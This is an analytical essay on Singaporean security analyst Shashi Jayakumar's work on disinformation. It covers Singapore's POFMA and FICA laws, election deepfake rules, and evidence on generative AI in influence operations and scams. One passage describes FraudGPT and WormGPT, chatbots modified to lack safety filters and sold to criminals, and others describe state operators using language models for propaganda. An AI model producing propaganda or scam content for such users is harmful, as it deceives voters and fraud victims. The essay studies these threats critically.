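# Shashi Jayakumar on generative AI, deepfakes and influence operations

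## Jayakumar's work on disinformation before generative AI, 2017 to 2022

Shashi Jayakumar is a Singaporean security analyst who has written and spoken about disinformation since 2017. He mainly argues that an outside power can cheaply use social media to turn Singapore's ethnic and religious groups against one another. He later added that generative AI, software that produces new text, images, sound or video on request, lets people with little skill use such methods.

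Jayakumar studied medieval history at Oxford and, according to his Kyiv Security Forum biography, took his doctorate there in 2001. In a talk to journalists in June 2025, published as the National Press Foundation's *Shashi Jayakumar Transcript* (2025), he recalled cold-calling Singapore's Ministry of Defence within weeks of the attacks of 11 September 2001. The ministry gave him his first job, which included counter-terrorism work. He belonged to the Administrative Service, the senior tier of the civil service, from 2002 to 2017. In April 2015 he became head of the Centre of Excellence for National Security, a research centre at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies (RSIS), which is both a think tank and a graduate school. He left in July 2023 to found a political-risk consultancy, SJK Geostrategic Advisory, according to his National Press Foundation biography. He was therefore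 still a civil servant, or had only just left the service, when he began to publish on disinformation, and much of what he wrote was advice to the government he had worked for.

Disinformation is false or misleading content spread to deceive, while misinformation is false content spread without that intent. An influence operation is an organised effort, often covert and often by a state, to change what people in a target society believe or do. A deepfake is video, sound or an image that AI has made or altered to show a person saying or doing something they did not. In January 2018 Jayakumar and five colleagues wrote a policy report on "fake news" for RSIS (2018). They distinguished organised campaigns to destabilise states from other kinds of fake news, such as falsehoods spread for profit, and concentrated on the campaigns, as he did in nearly everything he wrote in these years.

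### The 2017 article

The Straits Times, Singapore's main English-language daily, published Jayakumar's *Disinformation: An Old Security Threat Made New* on 8 August 2017. Six days later, RSIS published his commentary "Disinformation: Slow Burn Menace", with a note that a version had appeared in the newspaper. That version is probably the 8 August article, but the note does not give a publication date, and the newspaper's wording may differ from the RSIS text.

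In the RSIS text he argued that sophisticated disinformation campaigns belong among core national security threats, alongside terrorism and cyber attacks, because slow damage to a society's resilience can be as serious as sudden damage. In one method he described, operators fill a Facebook group with bots (automated accounts) and aim it at people who already hold similar views. The group looks popular, real people join, and in time the fake members no longer matter. Jayakumar was cautious about the evidence, writing that some researchers "think they have found" such groups and that it was "possible" these groups had emboldened supporters of Donald Trump in 2016.

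He also noticed that as German authorities and fact-checkers clamped down on fake news, the people behind it seemed to lie less and rely more on slanted presentation of true information. Any Singapore law would have to allow for that. His remedies came largely from his experience of countering violent extremism, where an official rebuttal sometimes hardened the belief it was meant to correct. He wanted credible voices from outside government, face-to-face discussion, and open talk about subversion through SgSecure, the national programme for preparing the public for terrorist attacks.

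Jayakumar wrote little about Singapore itself in the article. He wrote that "polyglot and multiracial" states rich in data would be tempting targets, but he offered this as a reason for more study and gave no Singaporean case.

### Evidence to the Select Committee

In January 2018 Parliament appointed a ten-member Select Committee on Deliberate Online Falsehoods and asked it, among other things, whether Singapore needed new laws. Jayakumar (2018) gave the committee a fuller version of his case in *Written Representation 59*, based on the low cost of disinformation. He argued that platforms hold enough data to build intimate profiles of their users, and cited a 2015 study in which an algorithm with 300 of a person's Facebook "likes" judged that person better than a spouse could. A hostile state can therefore tailor messages to individuals, hide its part in them, and pursue its aims more cheaply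 than by war. It also needs few people to do this. An expert from a western European country had told him that no more than ten individuals in Moscow, some paid and some acting from conviction, produced the disinformation aimed at that country. The state does not have to favour one side either, since Russian accounts in the United States had inflamed opposite sides of the same disputes.

In Singapore, this meant an aggressor might try to "peel off" one ethnic or religious group with appeals to its history and culture, and set it against other groups or the government. The country could become "a sandbox for subversion". His nearest real example was Indonesia's Saracen group, which took money to spread falsehoods. Investigators thought it had helped circulate attacks on the Chinese ancestry and Christian faith of Basuki Tjahaja Purnama, then governor of Jakarta. By one estimate, a single popular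 Saracen post could bring in 100 million rupiah, about US$7,500.

Some parts of this argument are weaker than others. The study of "likes" tested how well a computer judges personality, not whether it can change anyone's vote, and Jayakumar cited nothing for his statement that individual targeting had "corroded the democratic process". He did mention in a footnote critics who thought that Cambridge Analytica, the consultancy that profiled American voters in 2016, had oversold its methods. The Saracen case shows that a market for ethnic smears existed in neighbouring Indonesia, though the customers were engaged in domestic disputes. Jayakumar again called for "serious study" of how such campaigns affect multiracial states. The minister for home affairs and law, K. Shanmugam, soon treated Jayakumar's hypothesis as a premise of the debate. On the first day of hearings, 14 March, he cited Jayakumar's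 submission for the point that Singapore's mix of languages and races and its wealth of data made it a tempting target, as Salleh and other Straits Times reporters recorded in *Select Committee on Deliberate Online Falsehoods* (2018).

Jayakumar appeared in person the next day. Parliament of Singapore's *Select Committee on Deliberate Online Falsehoods* page lists him first among the witnesses, ahead of speakers from Ukraine, the Czech Republic and Latvia. He had drawn many of his examples from that part of Europe. Three of his colleagues at the centre testified later that month. According to an extract in RSIS's *National Security Implications* (2018), he told the committee that any country's chief of general staff would be making a serious error by leaving information warfare out of military planning.

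His written recommendations were all meant to accompany a law. He proposed a fact-checking body with grassroots participation, not necessarily run by the state; a regional centre on hybrid threats, modelled on NATO's centre in Riga; more critical thinking in schools; and a review of the psychological side of Total Defence, Singapore's doctrine that civilians share in defending the country. He also wanted "nuanced and calibrated" support for The Straits Times and the Chinese-language Lianhe Zaobao, so that the public would again regard them as the pre-eminent sources of news. This support conflicts somewhat with his belief in independent voices, since readers who distrust the government may also distrust newspapers it supports.

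The committee received 169 written submissions and heard oral evidence from 65 individuals and organisations before reporting in September 2018. The Parliament of Singapore's *Report of the Select Committee on Deliberate Online Falsehoods* concluded that states had already run information operations against Singapore. The committee heard some of the evidence in private, so outsiders cannot assess it. Its 22 recommendations included new legislation to let the government break the spread of a falsehood within hours. The committee gave AI more attention than Jayakumar had in his submission, which mentions it only in a phrase about fake groups run by "bots and AI". The report said that deepfakes had become relatively easy and cheap to make, and that the internet had democratised the weaponisation of information. Seven years later, Jayakumar used a similar word, "democratization", about generative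 AI.

### Facebook before the committee

In his 2025 National Press Foundation talk, Jayakumar played down the think-tank evidence, including his own. He said the "seminal moment" came when Facebook told the committee that content was not its business and that it would take no responsibility for it. In his view, this convinced the government that it could not trust the platforms. He traced the Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation Act of 2019 (POFMA) directly to the exchange between Shanmugam and Simon Milner, Facebook's head of public policy for Asia-Pacific.

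The official record of that day, 22 March 2018, supports part of this. According to Parliament of Singapore's *Summary of Evidence* (2018), Facebook said it did not require content to be true and did not decide what was true, and that a state that wanted a falsehood removed would have to issue a legally binding direction. But the company was less dismissive than Jayakumar remembered. It accepted that social media at its worst could corrode democracy, saw a valuable role for regulation, and offered to work with the government on the contents of a law.

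Milner's testimony to a British parliamentary committee a month earlier damaged trust at least as much. He had told the committee that Cambridge Analytica did not hold Facebook users' data, although he knew that it had obtained such data illegitimately. Under questioning in Singapore, he conceded that a reasonable person could think he had misled the British members. Shanmugam said at once that this gave the government reason to question whether Facebook would cooperate against falsehoods, as reported in The Straits Times' *Day 4* (2018).

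Some participants complained that the committee's staff had oversimplified or misrepresented their statements in these official summaries, according to Mothership's *Select Committee hearings slammed for misquoting attendees, being hardly consultative* (2018). But a case that November, which The Straits Times (2018) set out in a timeline, independently supports the summaries' account of Facebook's policy. Singapore's media regulator told the States Times Review, a website critical of the government, to take down an article. When the site refused, the regulator had internet providers block it and asked Facebook to deny access to the related post. Facebook answered that it had no policy against alleged falsehoods unless they might contribute to imminent violence or physical harm.

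The exchange with Facebook does not explain the law on its own. Legislation was in the committee's terms of reference from the start, and on the first day of hearings Goh Yihan, dean of law at Singapore Management University, had testified that existing statutes lacked speed, scope and adaptability. The exchange did show what the law needed to provide. Facebook would act on a binding order, and POFMA gave ministers the power to issue one.

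### The 2018 commentary on elections

The committee's members had noted that nobody had given them a detailed analysis of whether Singapore's electoral laws could cope with modern foreign interference. Two months after their report appeared, Jayakumar tried to start one in *Elections Integrity in Fake News Era*, an RSIS commentary published on 29 November 2018.

Jayakumar argued, following Facebook's former security chief Alex Stamos, that a foreign campaign would struggle to secure a particular election result but could quite feasibly throw an election into chaos. He cited the security agency's confidential briefing to the committee as a sign that this concerned Singapore, along with a swarm of Twitter bots that had appeared across Southeast Asia earlier that year. He admitted that the bots were unexplained and might have had nothing to do with Malaysia's general election. He concluded that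 "the threat therefore is real", but a reader cannot establish that from unexplained bots and a secret briefing.

Jayakumar thought elections were vulnerable in several ways. Singapore's Parliamentary Elections Act already barred foreigners from election activity, but firms like Cambridge Analytica sold manipulation to the highest bidder and worked partly in secret. Private messaging was another risk. During Brazil's 2018 election, organised propaganda spread through WhatsApp, and its owner, Facebook, did not heed calls to cut the forwarding limit from 20 people to five. He was also concerned about France, which was about to give judges 48 hours to decide whether an allegedly false claim could alter a vote. He expected hasty rulings on facts that were still emerging.

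Jayakumar argued that the government should be able to hold manipulation firms, and individuals within them, accountable for work done abroad that harms Singapore. His precedent was the Transboundary Haze Pollution Act, which applies the same principle to companies behind forest fires in neighbouring countries. He also wanted platforms to open their election "war rooms" to officials so that both sides could verify and investigate claims in real time, and he raised the possibility of compelling them by law. Officials and platforms would together act as a clearing house and settle disputes during the campaign, so that the judiciary would not have to.

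A clearing house of officials and companies would be quick, but a government is also a contestant in the election, and Jayakumar did not say who would check the clearing house when the disputed claim was about the ruling party. Goh Yihan had addressed this in March, when he told the committee that anyone whose statement the executive removes must be able to appeal, because the statement might turn out not to be false.

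Jayakumar ends the commentary by looking at future threats. He wrote that the people who set up fake accounts before the 2018 American midterms had hidden their identities far better than the Internet Research Agency, the Russian "troll farm", had two years before. He expected AI and "Deep Fakes", which he described as able to synthesise video and audio "indistinguishable from the real thing", to feature more and more. He discussed them only in that one parenthesis and gave no example or estimate of cost. But the point supported his legal argument that provisions aimed only at present threats would "quickly become anachronisms", because attackers keep changing their methods and defenders are mostly at a disadvantage.

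### POFMA and FICA

Parliament passed POFMA in May 2019. The law lets a minister order the author of a statement or a platform to publish a correction or take the material down, if the minister considers a statement of fact false and considers action to be in the public interest. The recipient must comply first, but can then ask the minister to cancel the order and, if that fails, appeal to the High Court. In *Second Reading Speech by Minister for Law, K Shanmugam*, Shanmugam said that many objections to the bill, including those about whether ministers, courts or an independent body should decide, repeated points the committee had already heard. Focus Malaysia's *Defending Malaysia against misinformation warfare* credits the law with curbing falsehoods but notes criticism that it could also curb legitimate dissent.

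In an early test of the law in November 2019, the editor of the States Times Review, who lived in Australia, ignored an order to correct a post about an alleged arrest. The government then directed Facebook to attach a correction notice. Facebook complied, although it had turned down the regulator's request a year earlier.

Jayakumar was shifting his emphasis from falsehoods to the divisions they exploit. In a talk during the Covid-19 pandemic, reported in GovInsider's *How nations can guard against misinformation*, he described false rumours of travel bans and troop deployments spreading through family WhatsApp chats, which the authorities could not reach. He put as much weight on racial tension and resentment of foreigners, and said that both adversaries and friends would be studying what these quarrels revealed. He also cautioned that some Southeast Asian fake-news laws were "illiberal",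 but did not name Singapore's.

A law against false statements cannot cover the slanted truths Jayakumar had described in 2017. The Foreign Interference (Countermeasures) Act (FICA) comes closer because it applies to covert foreign involvement, whether or not the content is false. In his 2025 talk, Jayakumar mistakenly dated the act to 2019. In September 2019 Shanmugam was still arguing that the government needed "the right tools" against foreign interference, as The Straits Times (2019) reported, and the bill had its second reading on 4 October 2021.

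FICA lets the authorities designate people as politically significant and require them to disclose foreign links. It also covers hostile information campaigns, the government's term for foreign influence operations that harm Singapore's interests. Officials can compel platforms to hand over technical information, even when a campaign is only about to begin, and can order them to block accounts. To explain the need for these powers, the Ministry of Home Affairs page *Singapore and Foreign Interference* describes a period of tension with an unnamed country in 2016 and 2017, when social media accounts dormant for years began to post commentaries and videos, many in Mandarin and aimed at Chinese-speaking Singaporeans. This is close to the "peeling off" that Jayakumar had warned of, although the ministry gives no measure of whether the posts changed anyone's mind.

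The government first used the account-blocking power in July 2024. It ordered five platforms, including X, Facebook and TikTok, to stop users in Singapore from seeing 95 accounts that it linked to Guo Wengui, an exiled Chinese businessman. The accounts had spread videos alleging that a foreign power was involved in choosing Singapore's new prime minister.

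## Generative AI, cheap deepfakes and elections, 2023 to 2025

POFMA and FICA apply to harmful content whether a person or a machine produced it. Jayakumar was fairly slow to treat generative AI as a separate problem. He discussed artificial intelligence in general in an RSIS commentary (Jayakumar, 2016), an earlier version of which ran in The Straits Times. He wanted Singapore's technologists, social scientists and officials to discuss the subject together and to put responsibility to humankind above the interests of research. Searches found no Straits Times article by him on generative AI between January 2023 and June 2025. The main sources for his views in those years are an essay, the abstract of a journal article, a commentary for the broadcaster CNA and his June 2025 talk to journalists.

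### His writing from 2023 to June 2025

On 1 March 2023, three months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Ang, Ho and Jayakumar (2023) wrote about the chatbot as an office tool in *The good, bad and unknowns of letting Singapore’s civil servants use ChatGPT*, for the news site TODAY. Jayakumar still treated disinformation as a separate subject. *Disinformation and hybrid threats*, his abstract for an Oxford talk that May, repeated his earlier warning about Singapore's diversity and did not mention AI.

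Jayakumar (2023) briefly brought the two subjects together that September in *Ethics and Philosophy and Technology Are Colliding Right Now*, an essay in Ang, Trajano and colleagues' RSIS bulletin, *Science, Technology and Security* (2023). He wrote that researchers had begun to point out that generative AI could help people synthesise dangerous substances, design chemical or biological weapons, or "turbocharge disinformation campaigns at scale". He was passing on other people's warnings and gave no example.

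Most of the essay is about regulation, and Jayakumar was pessimistic about it. He thought a pause in developing the most powerful models was unrealistic because rivals would use the time to pull ahead. He also thought a binding international agreement was probably decades away. He expected governments to praise AI rules in public while making sure the rules were not binding, as they had done with rules for cyberspace. For Singapore, he raised several questions without answering them, including whether to require watermarks on AI-made content and whether to restrict the open release of powerful models. Open release matters for disinformation because a company that runs a chatbot can refuse a request for propaganda or close the user's account, but it loses that control once anyone can download the model.

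Many of his colleagues shared this concern. A month after the essay, his former centre held its annual disinformation workshop, which included a panel on generative AI as a "new battleground" (RSIS, *CENS Workshop on DRUMS 2023*, 2024).

In June 2024 the Oxford Review of Economic Policy published *Disinformation, influence, and hybrid threats* (Jayakumar, 2024), a long article on Singapore's defences against subversion. Jayakumar left generative AI to the conclusion, where he still treated it as an addition to attackers' existing tools, writing that it "might further complement the already impressive toolkit of malign actors".

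A year later he was paying more attention to crime. In *Singapore's journey from cybersecurity to cybermaturity*, a CNA commentary published on 5 June 2025, he wrote that malicious actors had taken to scams "fuelled by AI-generated content and deepfakes". He thought the scale of such activity had blurred the line between cybercrime and threats to national security. The commentary is mainly about ransomware and data theft, and he did not discuss AI propaganda in it.

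### The claims in the June 2025 talk

Jayakumar gave his fullest account of AI and disinformation on 23 June 2025, in a few minutes of answers to questions. According to the National Press Foundation transcript, he said that "advanced persistent threats" had clearly begun to use AI, including deepfakes, alongside cyber attacks and disinformation. The security industry uses this term for well-resourced hacking groups, many of which work for states. His examples were deepfakes of Prime Minister Lawrence Wong and his predecessor, Lee Hsien Loong, some of which showed them peddling products. He thought a criminal syndicate was behind the recent one of Wong, so these examples provide little evidence about how states use deepfakes.

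He said more broadly that generative AI had brought a "democratization", so that people without much technical ability would be able, "either now or in the not too distant future", to use it for phishing (messages that trick people into handing over passwords or money) and to automate disinformation campaigns at scale. The vague timing makes the claim hard to test, since a lack of amateur campaigns in 2025 would not contradict it. He added that criminal syndicates might benefit in the same way.

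Jayakumar also worried about the defenders, saying that AI was helping them but "we always seem to be playing catch up". Singapore's government communicators were testing AI tools to summarise news reports and, in simulated crises, to draft press releases. Jayakumar gave no costs and named no campaign that had used AI against Singapore. When a reporter later asked whether AI had made attackers harder to identify, he said he was not a technical person. His claims are therefore best read as a security generalist's judgement, and testing them requires evidence from other sources.

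### A robocall for US$150

Shortly before New Hampshire's presidential primary on 23 January 2024, voters there received automated calls in what sounded like US President Joe Biden's voice. The calls asked them not to vote in the primary, Ong (2024) reported in *Deepfakes in an election year*. According to The Straits Times' *Go beyond laws to keep AI from tainting elections*, the message cost only US$150 to produce and reached thousands of voters. New Hampshire's attorney general, John Formella, estimated that 5,000 to 25,000 calls were made.

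The US$150 fee for making the recording comes to 0.6 cents a call if there were 25,000 calls, or 3 cents if there were 5,000. Steve Kramer, the political consultant who commissioned the recording, later put his total spending at about US$500, or between 2 and 10 cents a call.

The cost per call does not measure persuasion, however. The attorney general estimated only how many calls went out. Some people would not have picked up, or would have hung up after a few seconds. Others would have found it odd that a president was telling his own supporters to stay at home, and some of those who believed the message had never planned to vote. Suppose, purely for illustration, that Kramer spent US$500 on 10,000 calls, or 5 cents per call. If one call in a thousand kept a voter at home, he would have prevented ten votes at US$50 each. If only one in 10,000 did, he would have prevented a single vote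 for US$500. Nobody has measured the actual share of calls that kept a voter at home.

The production cost also does not include the risk of punishment. The Federal Communications Commission, the American telecoms regulator, fined Kramer US$6 million. But an attacker in a country that does not cooperate with American regulators would have much less to fear, and Jayakumar has mostly written about attackers of this kind.

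### More propaganda, or better propaganda?

Automated calls are much older than generative AI. Kramer could send every voter in New Hampshire the same recording, so he needed only one convincing imitation of Biden, which a good human mimic could have supplied. AI would matter more to an operation that needs new material every day.

In a 2025 paper in PNAS Nexus, Morgan Wack and colleagues studied an operation of that kind, DCWeekly, a website with ties to Russia that posed as an American news outlet. In September 2023 its operators began using an OpenAI language model to rewrite articles from other outlets. The researchers compared the site's output before and after the change, and ran a survey experiment in which people judged articles from both periods. With the model, the site published more and covered a wider range of subjects, and participants found the newer articles about as persuasive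 as the older ones.

This is good evidence for what Jayakumar said about scale, since output grew without the drop in quality one might have expected. But the study covers only one site, and other things changed at about the same time, including the outbreak of war in Gaza within weeks, which gave any propagandist more to write about. The survey measured how people responded to articles they were shown, not how many people would have come across them. And DCWeekly already belonged to an organised operation with its own ways of spreading stories, so the case fits his claim that capable groups are adding AI to their existing tools much better than his claim that amateurs can now do the same.

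Iran similarly used ChatGPT to produce political content during the 2024 American presidential campaign, which RSIS (2024) cited as a sign of growing risk. When OpenAI closed the accounts that August, it reported that most of the social media posts it had identified drew few or no likes, shares or comments. ChatGPT had made the content easier to write, but the Iranian operators still lacked an audience. RSIS also pointed to the deepfakes of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, that circulated after Russia's invasion in 2022. These appeared before ChatGPT, so some attackers were using synthetic video before the tools became widely available.

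Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton University, doubt that AI has changed election misinformation much. In December 2024 they reviewed 78 election deepfakes that the magazine WIRED had collected from around the world. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of them, or half. They concluded that content similar to the deceptive ones could have been made cheaply without AI. An editor can slow down a video, crop a photograph or put a false caption on a real one. They argued that misinformation succeeds mainly because people want to believe it, so a larger supply changes little.

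Kapoor and Narayanan's argument works well against the fear of a single devastating deepfake, and it fits the New Hampshire call. It works less well against Jayakumar's claim about automation. A list of notable deepfakes includes only fakes that somebody noticed, so it would miss thousands of dull machine-written comments that passed as ordinary people's opinions. Comparing the cost of one fake with and without AI is also little help in estimating the cost of the ten-thousandth. Language may matter more in Singapore than in the United States, because an outsider who wanted to reach Chinese, Malay and Tamil speakers separately once needed writers in each language, and a language model removes much of that expense. Kapoor and Narayanan's scepticism about whether anyone reads the results is still reasonable.

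### Scammers and detectors

The evidence that criminals have gained is stronger, at least on adoption. Chia (2024) reported in *Growing underground market for rogue AI sparks cyber-security concerns* that sellers on underground forums offered FraudGPT and WormGPT, modified chatbots without the usual safety filters, and had reportedly found more than 3,000 customers since July 2023. Buyers do not need to know how to get round a filter, which is what Jayakumar meant by democratisation. TechNode Global reported that the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime found a 600 per cent rise in mentions of deepfakes on Southeast Asian criminal forums and messaging channels in 2024. Mentions can include advertisements and idle talk, so the number of frauds may have grown much more slowly.

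Scammers also made some of the best-known deepfakes of Singapore's leaders. RSIS's *Deepfakes and the Dangers to National Security and Defence* (2024) describes a 2023 video in which Lee Hsien Loong, then prime minister, appeared to promote a cryptocurrency scheme in a television interview. A scammer can profit if a handful of viewers send money, but changing an election or turning ethnic groups against each other requires influencing far more people. The success of deepfakes in fraud is therefore weak evidence that they would succeed in politics.

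A more political fake showed Lee making inflammatory remarks about China, and it spread on an encrypted messaging service before it was debunked, according to the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy (2026). The school dates the video to June 2025, but its footnote cites a news report from 2024, when Lee publicly warned about such videos. Of the Singapore deepfakes from this period, this one comes closest to what Jayakumar feared, because relations with China are a sensitive subject in a country with a large Chinese majority. The content suggests a political motive, but the maker could have been a state, an activist or a prankster, since all of them could have used the same software.

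Two sources from 2026 support his remark that defenders are playing catch-up. In January, Lim Sun Sun, a communication professor, argued that people can generate fakes quickly and cheaply, while detecting them takes much costlier and more complex systems, according to Singapore Management University's *Fakes are good business* (2026). In June, the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore stated in *CSA’s Initiatives to Strengthen Singapore's Cyber Defences Amid an AI-Driven Threat Landscape* (2026) that attackers were increasingly using AI. Neither source measures the effect on voters, which could be small even if attackers use AI more widely, so neither settles the disagreement with Kapoor and Narayanan.

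Wilde (2025), in *Pyrite or Panic?*, accepted that deepfakes had become easier to make and harder to tell from real recordings, but put more hope in institutions than in digital tools. A court or a newspaper can ask where a recording came from and who vouches for it, even if software cannot spot a forgery. Defenders are also experimenting with AI, as Jayakumar had said. At the disinformation conference covered by RSIS (2026), a panel on AI in strategic communication included a Lithuanian crisis-management official and an editor who explained how The Straits Times does and does not use AI.

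### The elections of 2024 and 2025

Before Indonesia voted on 14 February 2024, a video circulated in which former president Suharto, his face and voice cloned with AI, urged people to support Golkar, the party he had once led. Ong reported that it drew 4.7 million views on X alone. A senior Golkar politician had posted it himself, and few Indonesians could have mistaken it for a new recording because Suharto had died in 2008. The video was domestic campaigning and was not meant to mislead people about its source. It shows that a party can use AI to draw on a dead leader's appeal.

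A deepfake in Pakistan the same month was more dangerous. In it, former prime minister Imran Khan appeared to announce that his party was boycotting the election, which could have kept his supporters at home. Like the New Hampshire call, it gave voters a false reason not to vote, and its makers needed people to believe it only until the polls closed.

Singapore's government wanted rules in place before its own election. Soon (2024), in *Safeguarding Elections from the Threats Posed by Artificial Intelligence*, wrote that by August 2024 the government was considering a temporary ban on deepfakes during campaigns, and noted that existing laws already dealt with false information, political advertising and foreign interference. On 9 September the government introduced a bill against digitally manipulated content that realistically shows a candidate saying or doing something they did not. Parliament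 passed the bill in October. Analysts interviewed by Chin (2024) for *Bill to combat deepfakes during election timely despite challenges* welcomed the timing but said much would depend on enforcement and public awareness.

The rules first applied in the 2025 general election. They cover content made with generative AI or altered by other digital means, and a misrepresented candidate can make a formal declaration and ask the returning officer, the official in charge of the election, to review the content (Marketing-Interactive, 2025). Including other digital methods was sensible in light of Kapoor and Narayanan's review, because a deceptive edit does the same harm whether or not AI was involved. The rules protect only candidates, and only during the election period. A fake video of a religious leader insulting another faith would be closer to the danger Jayakumar has described since 2017,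 and the government would have to use other powers against it. The Ministry of Digital Development and Information listed several in *Threat assessment of coordinated deepfake or synthetic media campaigns*, including POFMA for AI-made falsehoods and the Broadcasting Act for blocking "egregious content".

Foreign websites were a separate concern. On 22 October 2024 the government announced that it was blocking ten sites that it linked to foreign actors. *Information time bombs* (Jaipragas, 2024) describes how the sites looked unrelated and local because they had different names and designs and carried a good deal of everyday content. The operators deceived readers by posing as Singaporean. A language model would be an obvious way to fill such sites cheaply, as DCWeekly's operators had done, but people can also copy articles by hand, so the disguise alone does not make this a case of AI propaganda.

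Before the 2025 election, an expert at Singapore Management University said that Singapore was an attractive testing ground for foreign actors refining their tactics (Baharudin, 2025, *Community's Role Key in Battle Against Disinformation in GE2025*). CNA found 73 AI-generated videos about the election within days of the campaign's formal start, according to TechNode Global. So many videos so soon supports Jayakumar's point that the tools now require little skill. The count does not show that the videos were false, that foreigners made them or that they influenced anyone's vote.

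The best-documented foreign interference in that election did not depend on AI. On 25 April, eight days before polling day, the authorities ordered Meta to block Facebook posts by two politicians from the Malaysian Islamist party PAS and by a former Singaporean who had become an Australian citizen. The government objected that they were foreigners trying to influence the vote and that some of the posts appealed to Muslims along religious lines. Jayakumar told the journalists in June that the government had "acknowledged that there were foreign influence campaigns", which overstates a few posts by three identifiable people. The Elections Department Singapore's *Foreign interference* page describes interference as covert and deceptive, but these were ordinary posts that the three made under their own names. Their appeal to one religious group is nevertheless close to the "peeling off" that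 he had warned the Select Committee about. The ban on candidate deepfakes could not have stopped the posts, so the authorities relied on the older principle that foreigners may not campaign in Singapore's elections.

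## Social cohesion, attribution and the response he proposed in 2025

In his June 2025 talk, Jayakumar said much more about divisions among Singaporeans than about AI, because he expects a foreign operator to find an existing dispute and inflame it. Some years earlier, while he still ran his research centre, he told a conference that national security was as much about social cohesion as about firewalls, GovInsider reported.

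In the National Press Foundation transcript, Jayakumar returned to his 2018 warning about peeling off one ethnic group and said that a foreign power might do this with "civilizational calls". These invite people to identify with an ancestral civilisation, and through it with the state that claims to speak for it. About three-quarters of Singaporeans are ethnically Chinese. Jayakumar stressed that they are very different from people in China, but he thought such calls still appealed to some of them. He also listed other grievances that an operator could use: race, identity, privilege, LGBTQ issues and class envy. He said that Singapore was losing its "middle ground", the people who can disagree and still talk to one another, and thought this had gone further in parts of the West.

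Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs gives an example of such an appeal. Tharman Shanmugaratnam, who is of Indian descent, won the 2023 presidential election. Commenters on the Chinese video platform Ixigua wrote that Singapore was a "Chinese country" that should have Chinese leaders, and an article on WeChat and other Chinese apps warned that Singapore might fall into Indian hands. The ministry lists these posts only as a "potential case" of interference. Ordinary prejudice could have produced them without a state's help.

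Jayakumar offered less evidence that the middle ground was shrinking. He relied on his impressions of public life and cited no survey. Officials share the worry, and MCCY's speech *Maintaining Singapore's exceptionalism by building a “We-first” nation* describes views around the world moving to opposite extremes and warns that Singapore is not immune, but it gives no measurements for Singapore either. However, his account of how a campaign would work does not depend on the trend, because an operator needs only one group with a grievance, even if most people remain moderate.

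### The war in Ukraine

Jayakumar's main example was Singapore's reaction to Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Singapore condemned the invasion and was the only member of ASEAN, the Southeast Asian bloc, to impose sanctions. He said it soon became clear that "wide swathes of the population" did not necessarily agree, and that some people asked why a small country was inviting retaliation. Foreign-linked or foreign-owned accounts, mainly on TikTok, mocked "puny Singapore" for standing up to Vladimir Putin.

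An August 2022 Straits Times article, which SUTD reproduced as *Singapore's battle against disinformation and foreign influence bids*, quotes pro-Russian messages that circulated in Singapore. In one, the former American politician Richard Black praised Russia's restraint in not bombing buildings in Kyiv. A Facebook post compared the war to a fire, gave each country a part in it, and ended with "Singapore gets itself on fire". Because that post is a jibe about foreign policy, a minister could hardly correct it under POFMA.

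It is unclear how many Singaporeans objected to the sanctions. Lee Hsien Loong, then prime minister, said in August 2022 that most Singaporeans supported the government's position, including Chinese Singaporeans active on Chinese-language social media, according to Malay Mail (2022). Jayakumar gave no figure for his "wide swathes". Both could be right, since a large minority could have objected even if most Singaporeans supported the government.

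The effect of foreign accounts is also hard to separate from opinions that people already held. Experts Kok consulted for the South China Morning Post blamed social media echo chambers and a tendency to see outside powers in black and white. Fulcrum's *Unpacking Russia’s Twitter Disinformation Narratives in Southeast Asia* attributes the appeal of some pro-Russian stories in the region to existing anti-American and anti-Western feeling. Jayakumar said pro-Russian sentiment was stronger in Singapore's Muslim-majority neighbours, and he too pointed to history, anti-colonial feeling and a liking for strong leaders. A separate Fulcrum study of Malaysia deliberately collected pro-Russian posts from February and March 2022 to find out why people held such views, so it cannot show how common the views were.

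Some of the messages came from Singapore's own media. According to Radio Free Asia's *Singapore media regime whack-a-mole with Chinese misinformation (Part I)*, an anchor on the Mandarin television channel Channel 8 told viewers shortly after the invasion that Kyiv had "crossed Putin's line". The American government funds Radio Free Asia, so it has an interest in exposing Chinese influence. Radio Free Asia's *Singapore’s Chinese immigrant lifestyle websites push Beijing’s positions (Part II)* includes interviews with people in Chinatown, one of whom called Taiwan "America's lackey" and pointed to Ukraine's misery as a lesson. A few interviews in one neighbourhood cannot show where such opinions came from or how widespread they are.

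The home affairs ministry lists the online commentary on Ukraine, too, as only a potential case, and Jayakumar called the campaigns in Singapore small. The episode is therefore better evidence that Singaporeans disagreed about the war than that foreigners changed their minds. But the lesson he drew holds either way. He said that foreign policy communication could "no longer be an elite preserve" and that the government had to explain its decisions to ordinary people in plain terms. Lee did some of this in August 2022, when he said that Singapore had taken a firmer line than its neighbours because it was the smallest country in ASEAN and felt more vulnerable. He also urged people in his National Day Rally speech that month to be sceptical of what they read on social media.

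### Why Singapore seldom names the culprit

Attribution means establishing who is behind an operation and deciding whether to say so publicly. Jayakumar treated that decision as a matter of policy. He had a "strong sense" that Singapore knew who was behind some of the major disinformation campaigns and cyber attacks, including the 2018 theft of 1.5 million people's data from SingHealth, a public healthcare group. He said that if the culprit is a large and friendly state, the government may prefer to tell that state privately that it has been caught and should not do it again.

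He also explained why Singapore might get less help in identifying hackers than terrorists. In Afghanistan in 2001, the Americans found a surveillance video of a Singapore subway station and passed it on, which helped to uncover a terrorist plot. But a friendly state that sees someone probing Singapore's computer systems may keep quiet, because it might want the same access one day.

To illustrate the silence, Jayakumar said he had searched the Select Committee's 2018 report and found 38 mentions of Russia and none of China. The report's executive summary, published by the Parliament of Singapore, does not mention China and uses the word "Russian" once, in a passage about Russian citizens who went to fight in Ukraine. The committee was also discreet about Russia there, describing "Jenna Abrams", a fictitious American with more than 70,000 Twitter followers, only as a "foreign-linked" account,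 although Russia's Internet Research Agency had run it.

How often a country is named is a poor guide to whether the committee suspected it. In 2018 Russian operations in Europe and the United States were among the best documented, so any survey of foreign cases would mention Russia often. According to the Parliament of Singapore's summary of one private session, the researcher Gulizar Haciyakupoglu described how "country X" had penetrated "country Y" through journalists, businessmen, students and academics. She also saw signs that a state was using news articles and social media to influence particular groups in Singapore. The published summary does not identify that state, so readers cannot tell whether it was country X.

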